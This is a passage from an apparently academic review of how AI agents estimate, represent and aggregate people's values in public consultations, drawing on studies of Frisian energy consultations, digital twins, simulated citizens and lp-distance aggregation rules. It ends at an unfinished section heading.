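Liscio and colleagues want the agent to check its interpretation with participants, but following up with everyone would be impractical in most consultations. They therefore tested a *disambiguation strategy*, a rule for choosing whom to ask first. The agent starts with the people whose points seem to conflict most with their reasons, on the theory that its worst mistakes will be about them.

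To measure conflict, it ranks each person's values twice, by method C and by method M, and calculates the *Kemeny distance* between the rankings:

d = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |x(C)ⱼₖ − x(M)ⱼₖ|

Here x is 1 if a ranking puts value j above value k, −1 if it puts j below k, and 0 if they tie. The ½ is there because the sum counts every pair twice. A pair adds 0 if the rankings agree on it, 1 if only one of them has a tie, and 2 if they put it in opposite orders. Five values make ten pairs, so the maximum is 20.

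The distance between Jelle's choice ranking (C) and his motivation ranking (M) is 12. Three values rank above leadership in his choices but below it in his one motivation, which adds 6. The six pairs that don't involve leadership are ties under M but not under C, which adds the other 6. Half of his apparent inconsistency therefore comes from values he didn't write about.

The measure is flawed because it can rate people as inconsistent when their motivations name no values, even though they cannot have contradicted their choices. A resident whose motivations mention none of the five values has a five-way tie under M. If that resident's choice-based ranking has no ties, the distance is 10. This is above the dataset average of 8.0, so the agent would count the resident as more inconsistent than average. Liscio and colleagues found that their strategy kept selecting people who had written fewer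 motivations than average.

In the experiment, the language model RobBERT learned to label values in the Dutch motivations, starting with those of 10% of the available participants. In each of five rounds, the strategy selected another 39 people, and the model received the annotators' existing labels for their motivations. The researchers then tested the model on participants it had not seen. They compared the strategy with picking 39 people at random and with picking the motivations the model was least certain about.

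All three approaches did about equally well, and starting with the most inconsistent people brought no benefit. With roughly 30% of the motivations, each approach came close to the F1 score of 0.64 that the program reached with all of them. (F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, and a perfect score is 1.)

That result concerns how to train a program efficiently. It doesn't show that asking is useless to the person asked. If an agent has misread Jelle, his answer corrects the agent's estimate of his values, even if it doesn't improve the estimates for anyone else. The experiment measured only the effect on others. It would be worth repeating with real participants and a measure of conflict that ignores ties caused by silence.

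Labelling errors seem to matter less than the choice of method. Replacing the annotators' labels with RobBERT's changed the combined method's rankings by an average Kemeny distance of 1.88, roughly one reversed pair, while the rankings from choices and from motivations differed by 8.0. The 1.88 figure is probably too low because RobBERT had been trained on the same motivations it was labelling.

### Do people's reasons reveal their values?

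Every method that did well takes the motivations at face value, but psychologists have good evidence against doing so. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings, then said which was best and why. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

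A resident who has lived through a fight over wind turbines is more likely than the shoppers to have a real reason to report, but may still report it unreliably. Research on *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another, suggests that people can give a sincere and sensible reason for a position they did not take. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall and colleagues had 160 people rate moral statements on a form, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When the participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

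Liscio and colleagues have a partial answer. They say they want to support participation, not to model how people reach moral decisions, which may depend more on intuition than on reasoning. In participation, a stated reason carries some weight whatever first prompted it. For example, a resident who writes that the landscape must come first has given the council a claim to answer.

This supports using what people write, but not drawing conclusions from what they leave out, which methods M and MC both do. Scheffler's premise is that people who value something will treat it as a reason where it is relevant, but they may not list every reason in a text box at the end of a twenty-minute consultation. For example, fairness worried some Frisian participants but rarely appeared in their written motivations.

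Some people are also more likely than others to leave things out. A resident who writes fluently can name a value for each of six options, and the agent will base the ranking on those reasons. Someone who writes three words, or writes in a second language, gets a ranking that is mostly ties or mostly based on other people's associations. The matrix has the same bias, because only people who wrote something contributed to it.

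Liscio and colleagues argue that the best remedy for these problems is to consult the participants. They suggest letting people adjust the ranking itself as well as check the labels. This would catch many errors, such as an agent's failure to see why Jelle chose storage. But choice blindness is a problem for this remedy too, since many people in Hall's experiment accepted a false record of their own views.

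### Estimation by language models

RobBERT could label motivations only after people had labelled a large number for it. Newer language models can do this from an instruction alone and can also read a long conversation. Estimation now takes much less work, but someone still has to decide what counts as a correct estimate.

Human readers are an unreliable standard for value estimates because they can disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues asked five people to mark the values in 50 of the Frisian motivations, using 20 categories from a general psychological list. Their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.0144). They agreed fairly well on the topic of each text (0.514), so they understood what residents were writing about but saw different values in it. The sample is small, and a list made for the case might have worked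 better. But experts with more text to read also disagreed. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six specialists read 12 full interviews and named the most prominent values in each, and their agreement was only 0.389 on a similar scale.

Dobrinoiu and colleagues then tested whether a model could predict how each particular reader would label a text. Its average F1 was 0.217 with no information about the reader, and about 0.35 with ten examples of how that reader had marked sentiment, emotion, argument and topic. They used a small model from 2024, so the low scores are weak evidence about current models, but the improvement suggests that a value label depends partly on who is reading. If so, an F1 of 0.64 means a program comes fairly close to one team's reading of the motivations.

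A better comparison is with what people report about themselves. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat casually with a chatbot over several weeks. A language model then filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire as it predicted each person would. Its answers correlated with the participants' own at about 0.58. The model gave exactly the same score for a value 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time, though always guessing 4 on the six-point scale would come within one point of half the possible answers. When participants saw both profiles without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers.

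The other five show that questionnaires can also be inaccurate. One misread some of the questions, and another thought that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle.

The model's typical mistake, which also affects the Delft methods, was to rate a value low because it hadn't come up. One participant had given national security a 5 in the questionnaire but never discussed it in his chats, so the model gave it a 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it. A designer can tell a model not to do this. In *Value Faces* (2026), 12 models rated people's values from 245 conversations. Their instructions stated that "absence of evidence is NOT evidence of non-value" and provided a separate code for values that never came up. Even so, two models' ratings of the same value in the same conversation differed by 0.84 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

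The participant's reaction to his score of 2 matters more for the idea of asking people. After reading the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues think he relied too much on the model. Another participant, who had given care for nature a 5 and received a 2, also decided that the model's score was reasonable, since she cared about nature but did little for it. Her response looks more like reflection. An agent that records only whether people accept its estimate could not distinguish between these responses.

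Talking with an agent may change the values a person reports, even when the agent proposes nothing. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Those who had talked to a model then gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on Schwartz's questionnaire (an effect size of 0.37 to 0.51). The increase was mainly in self-enhancement, which covers success and power. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

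A consultation, however, records its results straight after the conversation. If an agent talked residents through the energy options first, it might find them somewhat more concerned with their own advantage than they would be a day later. Their written reasons would also be a less reliable guide to their values, because participants' advice in the experiment kept words and ideas from the chat. An agent that inferred values from such a text would partly be reading what a model had contributed. A brief question about one motivation may well influence people less than ten minutes of discussion, but nobody has tested this in a consultation.

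Organisers can limit the agent's influence on participants by collecting the points and the reasons before the agent writes anything to them. The agent can then ask an open question, such as which values mattered most and whether any are missing from the list, before it shows its own estimate. If the organisers keep both the original answers and the later corrections, they can see how far people moved towards the agent's view.

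## When does an agent represent a person faithfully?

Once an agent has estimated what a participant values, it can also act for that participant by commenting on drafts, answering other people or casting a vote. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good representative as one that leads the decision to outcomes worth as much as the ones the participant would have brought about. The paper argues that the agent need not say exactly what the participant would have said.

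### Equal outcomes instead of equal words

Jarrett and colleagues describe a collective decision as a series of rounds. In each round, participants read something, such as a question or a draft, and respond to it. A procedure, such as a vote or an AI mediator, turns their responses into the next thing they read. The last text or result is the outcome, and each participant gets a payoff from it, for example how strongly he or she agrees with a final statement. An agent takes over some or all of a participant's responses. There are three ways to define when this makes no difference:

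- *Same words.* In every situation, the agent is as likely to write any given text as the participant is. Such an agent is a clone. A clone of Jelle would reproduce his spelling mistakes, which have no bearing on where the turbines go.
- *Same steps.* The agent may write something different, but each round must leave things equally good on average, under every way of scoring a situation and the response to it. This is still very strict, because a score could depend on Jelle's spelling.
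- *Same final payoffs.* The agent may write anything, as long as the outcome is worth the same on average to everyone at the end.

An agent that meets one of these conditions also meets those below it. Jarrett and colleagues choose the last one, and prove that it admits more agents than the others whenever some feature of a text, such as its style, affects nobody's payoff. They then measure how far an agent falls short of it:

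representativity = max L( E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω̃)] )

Here ω is the outcome when people respond themselves, and ω̃ is the outcome when agents respond for some or all of them. Q lists what an outcome is worth to each participant, E averages over chance, and L is the gap between the lists for ω and ω̃. The maximum runs over a chosen set of procedures and ways of valuing outcomes, so an agent's score is its worst case. Despite the name, a higher score is worse, and a perfect representative scores 0.

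The measure also counts a gap when an agent wins its user a better deal than the user would have won themselves. It is therefore better suited to delegates, who do what their voters would do, than to trustees.

### The test on British discussion groups

Jarrett and colleagues tried out the idea on discussions that Google DeepMind had collected for the Habermas Machine. Groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom considered political questions, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, the AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The data covered 1,662 discussions and 2,290 people. The researchers trained their agents on 1,332 discussions and tested them on the other 330, with no person or question in both sets.

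The agents replaced the participants only in writing critiques of the draft. Each agent read the question, the draft, the participant's opinion on the question, and what the participant had written about other questions. The researchers trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on the real critiques in the training set. They compared the models' critiques with those from the same models without this training and with those written by people.

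One participant, for example, supported a tax on large fortunes but feared that a severe one would drive the wealthy abroad. The larger trained agent agreed with the draft and repeated that worry. The smaller trained agent wrote only that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well". Without training, the smaller model questioned the tax itself and made up a figure of £45 billion.

To estimate payoffs, the researchers used a model that predicts how strongly each participant would agree with a statement. Predicted agreement fell significantly when untrained agents replaced one participant or the whole group, but fell little or not at all when trained agents did. The researchers also used a much larger language model to judge whether the final statements fitted the real critiques as well as the original statements did. The statements scored 13% below the ceiling when the small untrained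 model replaced one person and 30% below when it replaced everyone. The larger trained agents did notably better.

These results show that training helps, but they are weaker evidence that an agent can stand in for someone. The participants had already written their opinions on the question, and those opinions are the hardest part to predict. Nobody asked the participants whether the critiques represented their views, although Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the firmest test of a representative. The experiment also used only one mediator and one way of estimating payoffs, so the researchers did not look for the worst case in the definition. They present their agents as a tool for trying out decision procedures and do not recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

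### What the definition lets through

Suppose a resident opposes turbines in the IJsselmeer because they would spoil the view, but her agent argues against them by claiming that climate change is a hoax. If the procedure counts only positions for and against, the outcome is the same, so judged by outcome alone the agent represented her faithfully. The resident would still be right to feel misrepresented, since her neighbours now believe something false about her and the council never heard her actual objection, which it could have answered.

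The definition can accommodate this if the record of the discussion counts as part of the outcome, so that payoffs depend on what the agent said as well as on where the turbines go. The agent would then have to say everything its user cares about having said. Only the user can say what that includes, so this change to the definition still requires asking people.

Large groups create a different problem, because one person rarely changes the result. In the Frisian consultation, an agent that put all of one resident's 100 points on the wrong option would have moved that option's average by at most 0.07 points, while the closest two options were 2.28 points apart. If residents care only about the order of the options, an agent that filled in one resident's points at random would have scored 0, the best possible score.

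Jarrett and colleagues also found that, even in groups of three to five, their mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed sharply from the others. They think this explains why replacing one person with an agent made so little difference to the judge. An agent could therefore misrepresent a group's one dissenter, the person who most needs a faithful representative, without lowering its score.

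Replacing everybody with agents at once makes errors easier to see, but it doesn't catch all of them. If two agents mix up their users and each casts the vote of the other's user, the totals stay the same, and both agents pass even though each misrepresents its user.

The definition allows a stricter test, because the evaluator chooses the set of procedures. If the set includes a vote that this participant alone decides, the agent has to get this participant's choice right. To test this in practice, the evaluator hides some of the person's real choices from the agent and checks whether it can predict them. Most research on digital twins, which are models of particular people, does roughly this.

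### How accurate agents can produce the wrong majority

Predicting each person well is still not enough to get the collective result right. Suppose 52% of citizens favour a measure, and every citizen has an agent that votes for them. The result depends on which citizens the agents get wrong:

| Votes the agents misstate | Agents that vote correctly | Expected support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52% |
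| 15% of supporters and 15% of opponents | 85% | 51.4% |
| 15% of supporters and 5% of opponents | 89.8% | 46.6% |

The agents in the last row are more accurate than those in the middle row, yet they reverse the majority. Misstating 15% of the 52% who are supporters removes 7.8 points of support, while misstating 5% of the 48% who are opponents adds only 2.4. When agents misstate both sides at the same rate, most of the errors cancel out. The rest pull the expected result towards 50% but not past it, as long as agents are right more often than wrong.

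Equal error rates can still flip a small vote by chance. With 1,000 citizens and independent errors, the 15% error rate would flip the result about one time in ten. With 100,000 citizens, this would practically never happen, but the lopsided errors would almost always produce the wrong result. Adding voters therefore helps only when the errors don't favor one side.

Language models do make errors that are biased in one direction. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two models predict the votes of thousands of survey respondents in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They gave the models each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but for some groups their predicted vote share was off by 10 percentage points or more.

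Removing a fact from the profiles sometimes helped. Removing gender cut the largest error for a gender group by 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22% for a small Llama model, but removing race raised the average error across groups by more than 40%. Neither change reduced individual accuracy, so a designer who checked only that would have missed both effects. Asking the model several times and taking its most common answer didn't help, because this doesn't remove a mistake the model makes every time. Telling the model to be fair could double a group's error. Qi and colleagues point out that treating groups alike is the wrong goal here, because the groups do vote differently.

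Voting advice shows a similar pattern. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), for just under 70% of German voters, a model gave the same recommendation as a method based on experts' ratings of the parties. But the model almost never recommended Die Linke or the BSW. If it had cast the votes, those two parties would have lost most of their support.

*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports more hopeful results from more than 50,000 AI voters that stood in for people who had abstained, across 363 cases of participatory budgeting and national elections. Voting methods designed to produce fairer outcomes withstood the agents' biases and inconsistencies better than other methods did. Qi and colleagues reconcile this with their own findings by noting that pooling votes absorbs random errors but not errors shared by a whole group. Organisers therefore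 need to test for shared errors before relying on any voting method to correct them.

### How well models predict individual choices

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested how well language models could predict people's political choices, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Their study is also the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). Volunteers on a website compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The data contained 8,719 choices by 267 people about 67 proposals. The researchers trained six language models on data from half of the participants and had them predict the choices of the other half.

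The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also beat a simple rule which assumed that left-wing participants always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing participants Bolsonaro's. The models had learned more than party loyalty, because they were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

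In this test, however, the models knew only a participant's profile, such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation, and none of that person's choices. Two people with the same profile would get the same prediction, so the models were predicting the choices of a type of person rather than an individual. They were also more accurate for liberals and for people with a college education. In some cases, reversing the order of the two proposals changed their answer more than 30% of the time.

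Predictions that are too crude to represent a person can still improve an estimate for a group. The choices of a random 5% of the participants explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions of the choices of 20% of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%.

Later researchers gave the models far more information about each person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews how well these earlier twins performed. Twins made from interviews predicted people's answers to a general social survey 83% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Twins made from over 500 survey answers reached 88% on a similar comparison.

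Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the survey-based twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics to privacy. For each outcome, they measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. They also measured the correlation, which shows whether the twins can tell people apart:

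| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model that knows nothing about the person does almost as well as the twins' 75% accuracy, because many people give answers near the middle and a guess near the middle is never far off. The 500 answers did help the twins tell people apart, but the correlation of 0.2 was weak, and it was even lower on political questions.

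The twins' errors were also systematic. Twins were more willing than the people they modeled to pay taxes for health care and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate views. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of 164 outcomes. A council of such twins would be more moderate and more agreeable than the population it represented.

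Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1. The newer models they tried, up to Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, but models have improved since and may now do better. The results also differ from the earlier scores partly because the earlier tests used well-known surveys and experiments, which the models may have seen in training, while the new studies included material they couldn't have seen.

An agent also needs information that is relevant to the decision. Jarrett and colleagues' agents did much worse with only a demographic profile than with a person's opinions and critiques from other debates, and adding the profile to those texts made almost no difference. Peng and colleagues' twins had hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and spending, but few were closely related to the new questions. An agent for a decision about wind turbines would probably learn more from a short conversation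 about turbines than from a long personality test.

### The Swiss lawmaker agents

Politicians should be easier to represent than private citizens, because they leave a long public record of votes and speeches. The second chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis describes agents for 138 members of the Swiss parliament from six parties. A language model turned each lawmaker's record from 2003 to 2023 into a network that links documents, policies, votes and the groups affected. The agents used these networks to write position statements on 12 legislative projects that went to a popular vote from 2024 onwards.

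Each agent started from a lawmaker's actual vote on the project and supplied reasons for it, so it did not have to predict the vote. The study therefore tests whether an agent can reconstruct the thinking behind a known position, which Jarrett and colleagues' definition leaves out.

For each party, a mediating model combined the statements into a common text, and the agents rated how well the text represented them. After five rounds, Gudiño-Rosero compared each text with the party's official press release on the same project, measuring the share of the party's internal factions that felt represented, according to their agents. The generated text did better on 9 of 10 projects for the centrist party Die Mitte, 10 of 12 for the Social Democrats, 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party, and 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party.

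These results depend on how well the agents represent the lawmakers, though, because the agents did the judging. Gudiño-Rosero checked this by having a model rate the press releases again, using what the same lawmakers had said in parliament about those projects. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.54 for the Greens, but at only 0.25 for Die Mitte and 0.22 for the People's Party. The striking result for Die Mitte therefore comes from agents whose ratings only weakly matched those based on its members' speeches. More reassuringly, the generated texts still did better for Die Mitte on 6 of 7 projects when the speeches replaced the networks as the basis for judging, although no lawmaker took part in either check.

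Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative views may be more varied, or that left-wing politicians more often say explicitly what they want done. The models' training data may also play a part. Whatever the cause, a parliament of such agents would represent some parties better than others. Press releases are also an odd benchmark, because parties write them to persuade voters and show unity, not to list internal disagreements.

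### Should simulated citizens inform policy?

Simulated citizens are more disputed than agents that represent lawmakers, who can at least object to what their agents do. A government might consult simulated citizens in place of people it never contacted. Supporters usually make a modest case for them. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) recommends using simulations early on to compare many policies, and only to support decision-makers, never to replace them. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked with emergency planners who at first distrusted the simulations but used them in their preparations after several cycles of design and checking.

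Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, accept that simulations have value in policy but object to the conditions under which governments might adopt them. One worry is that a simulation may be wrong without anyone finding out, since nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies a government rejected. Another is that an accurate simulation could be misused, and better models increase this risk even as they reduce the risk of error. A good simulation of how immigrants respond to policy could help improve housing and health services, but a hostile government could also use it to find which enforcement tactics would drive out the most people.

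They therefore propose three preconditions:

- **No false neutrality.** Governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings. Past data about these groups partly reflect past discrimination, so developers should also check the results against what the communities themselves report.
- **Participation.** The people whom developers simulate should help to choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, and should be able to contest the results before anyone uses them.
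- **Accountability.** The public record should name who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice. Someone independent should check it, and the people affected should have a way to challenge its use.

These conditions would remove much of the time and money that simulations save. If a council must involve tenants in designing, checking and interpreting a simulation of tenants, it could often just ask them what they want. This is a good reason not to replace real tenants with simulated ones, but the conditions seem too strict for a council that only wants to find confusing questions in a draft survey. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) separates such exploratory uses from two that require more of the model: standing in for a human sample and forecasting how a population will respond.

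Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, draw similar lines for political parties that want to simulate focus groups. Their rules depend first on what the party wants to learn, then on how much damage a wrong answer could do:

| What the party wants | What is at stake | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| To learn how voters form views together | Anything | A real focus group, with AI only assisting |
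| To compare messages or scenarios | Internal brainstorming | Invented personas or simulations using data about voters |
| To compare messages or scenarios | Limited, reversible decisions | Simulations using data about voters, with human correction where possible |
| To compare messages or scenarios | Advertising and other costly choices | Simulations corrected by people, then a test on real voters |

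The first row is strict because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and lose minority views. Novelli and colleagues also warn that a faction within a party could rerun a simulation until it produced the answer the faction wanted, and that party staff who stopped talking to voters would gradually lose the skill of interpreting them.

Real focus groups are a flawed standard too. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a political communication scholar interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), notes that they have long included too many white, middle-class and educated people. Stromer-Galley still expects simulations to be further from the public than focus groups are, and worries that politicians will repeat an artificial version of public opinion until it shapes the real one.

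Recent experiments support keeping simulations out of decisions that depend on discussion. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) uses data from America in One Room, a US deliberative poll in which people answer questions before and after discussing them. It reports systematic biases in simulated opinions that could mislead policy decisions, and warns against using simulations without validating them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports a similar comparison with a Korean poll on nuclear reactors and argues against letting simulated participants stand in for the public. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), simulated Americans are more polarised than real ones and differ too little from others in their own party. Giving each persona its own stable traits reduces the problem, but the paper still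 rejects simulation as a substitute for a survey.

Comparing policies in a simulation can also mislead. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing what simulated people are told can change what kind of people the model simulates. Suppose a council asks simulated residents about a wind park, then asks again with compensation on offer. The model may have learned from its training data that compensation usually comes up where people are already angry about turbines. It would then simulate angrier residents the second time, and the council might conclude that compensation reduces support.

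For all of these reasons, it would be hard to simulate the 98% of Súdwest-Fryslân's residents who did not take part in the consultation. Many of them probably cared less about energy than the 1,376 participants did, so even the participants' reasons would be a poor guide to theirs. A simulation could still help the municipality decide whom to approach in person, for instance by showing which groups' simulated answers change most from one model to another.

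## How can individual value estimates be combined into a collective one?

A council with an estimate of every participant's values still needs to combine them into a single result it can act on, for example by averaging them. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) treats averaging as one of a family of methods that look for the collective value system closest to the individual ones. The methods differ in how much weight they give to large distances between the collective system and the individual ones, and this can determine which policy is chosen.

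### The closest compromise

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, applied the method to the Frisian consultation. For rankings, they measure the distance like this:

Uₚ = ( Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ |Rᵢⱼ − Sⱼ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Rᵢⱼ is the position of value j in person i's ranking, and Sⱼ is its position in the collective ranking. Person i's influence is wᵢ, which is 1 for everyone if all people count equally. The program looks for the positions S that minimize U. These positions can be fractional, such as 2.5.

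The decision-maker chooses p, which can be any number from 1 upwards. At p = 1, one person who is four places away from the result counts as much as four people who are one place away. At p = 2, that person counts as much as 16 such people, and at p = 3 as much as 64. As p grows, the largest distance matters more and more, and at p = ∞ nothing else counts:

U∞ = max |Rᵢⱼ − Sⱼ|

Three settings of p have simple solutions. When everyone has equal influence, p = 1 gives each value its median position, p = 2 gives the mean, and p = ∞ gives the midpoint between the highest and lowest positions. Other settings need a numerical search, but statisticians already have fast algorithms for this kind of problem, which they call ℓp-regression.

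The method runs twice, once for the value-option matrices and once for the rankings. The decision-maker can use a different p each time.

### Five citizens and two plans

The formula also works with weights in place of positions. Suppose five citizens each divide a weight of 1 between sustainability and landscape. They give sustainability 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and landscape the rest. Plan A scores 10 on sustainability and 2 on landscape, while plan B scores 6 and 9. If s is the weight on sustainability, the plans' overall scores are:

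A = 10s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 8s

B = 6s + 9(1 − s) = 9 − 3s

Plan A is ahead when s is above 7/11 (about 0.64), so four of the citizens prefer A and the fifth prefers B.

| Setting | Collective weight on sustainability | Sum of the five distances | Largest distance | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 8.40 | 6.60 |
| p = 2 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.56 | 7.28 | 7.02 |
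| p = ∞ | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 6.00 | 7.50 |

Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ brings the result closer to the fifth citizen's weight, but the council then adopts a plan that four of the five citizens oppose. The p = ∞ result, 0.5, depends only on the two most extreme citizens, so the other three could hold any weights between 0.1 and 0.9 without changing it.

### Are the labels earned?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. The labels go back to González-Pachón and Romero (2016), in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, who derived three ethical principles as special cases of minimising a distance. Jeremy Bentham wanted to maximise total welfare, and p = 1 minimises the total distance. Rawls was concerned with the worst-off, and p = ∞ minimises the largest distance. (Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out the third principle, the Marxian one, because it often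 has no solution.)

Both comparisons assume that people are worse off the further their own weights are from the collective weights. But citizens live with the chosen plan, and the weights are only used to choose it. If the plan scores measure welfare, a utilitarian would add each plan's scores across the five citizens, which gives 36.4 for A and 35.1 for B. This total always favours the same plan as the mean weight does, so the utilitarian setting on this measure is p = 2.

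At p = 1, the chosen plan can differ from the one with the higher total. If the fourth citizen's weight were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the median would still be 0.8 and p = 1 would still lead to plan A, but plan B would have the higher total, by 35.7 to 34.8. With two values and two plans, the median is above 0.64 exactly when most citizens prefer A, so p = 1 follows the majority and "majoritarian" would be a better name for it.

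The "egalitarian" setting, p = ∞, can lead to the plan that is worse for the worst-off citizen. With the original weights, both this setting and a rule that protected the worst-off citizen lead to plan B, whose lowest score from any citizen is 6.3, compared with 2.8 for plan A. But if the fifth citizen's weight were 0.4, the midpoint would rise to 0.65 and p = ∞ would lead to plan A. That citizen would score plan A at 5.2, while the lowest score for plan B would still be 6.3.

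Rawls was also thinking of people with few opportunities and little income, who may not have unusual opinions. Under this formula, a rich landowner who cares only about his view can be the "worst-off" person, but a poor tenant with average values never is. The formula also counts only the largest single gap, so someone who is two places from the result on one value takes priority over someone who is 1.9 places away on all five.

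*Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies a closely related problem, in which each resident proposes how to divide a budget and the council has to combine the proposals. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want to spend everything on landscape and the other 40 want to spend everything on sustainability. Averaging the proposals gives a 60–40 split. Minimising the total distance from the proposals gives all the money to landscape. Minimising the largest distance from any proposal gives a 50–50 split, even if one side has 99 residents and the other has one.

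Elkind and colleagues compared eight rules and found that the average did best on fairness. Its main weakness is that people can gain by exaggerating. The researchers consider this less serious in large groups where nobody can predict what others will propose. Because the average isn't named after a philosopher, a council is also less likely to mistake it for a complete theory of justice, which may be an advantage.

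### Results for the Frisian consultation

Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the estimated value systems of 795 Frisian participants, giving each participant equal influence. They treated differences of up to 0.05 as ties. The table shows each value's position in the collective ranking, with 1 as the top.

| Value | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 10 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
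| Nature and landscape | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Leadership | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Cooperation | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Self-determination | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

At p = ∞ all five values tie. Two residents with exactly opposite rankings are enough to cause this, however everyone else ranks the values, because the midpoint of their two ranks is third for every value. A large consultation is likely to include people with nearly opposite rankings, so a council that chose p = ∞ out of concern for minorities would learn nothing about what those minorities want.

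The egalitarian setting produces a collective ranking that places no value above another, but the distance measures do not reflect this problem. Compared with p = 1, this setting reduces the largest gap between a participant and the collective ranking from three places to two, and raises the average gap by only 8%.

At both ends of the scale, p = 1 and p = ∞, all cells of the value-option matrix are equal, so a council could not use it to choose between options. At p = 2, each cell is the share of participants for whom a value was relevant to an option. The highest shares were 45.2% for leadership under "the municipality takes the lead", 39.6% for self-determination under "residents do it themselves", and 34.9% for landscape under a few large sites. No share reached half, so every cell is 0 at p = 1. At p = ∞, every cell is 0.5, because each cell was 1 for at least one participant and 0 for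 another.

Many participants explained few of their choices, so the 45.2% in the informative matrix at p = 2 doesn't mean that the other 54.8% considered leadership irrelevant.

The choice of p was also a smaller source of uncertainty here than the choice of estimation method. No setting of p ranks leadership above landscape or cost-effectiveness. But leadership came last when Liscio and colleagues estimated values from participants' points alone, and first when they used only the written motivations.

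Estimation errors also do more damage at some settings than at others. Suppose an agent estimated the fifth citizen's weight on sustainability as 0.1 when it was actually 0.7. Correcting the error leaves the median at 0.8 and raises the mean from 0.66 to 0.78, so plan A wins either way. But the midpoint rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which changes the council's decision from B to A.

The person whose estimated values are furthest from everyone else's is also someone an agent is likely to have misread. Amber's agent, in the COVID-19 example, therefore treated her distance from society as a reason to check its estimate. At p = ∞ the most extreme estimates have all the influence, so organisers should at least confirm them with the people concerned.

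### Results for the European Values Study

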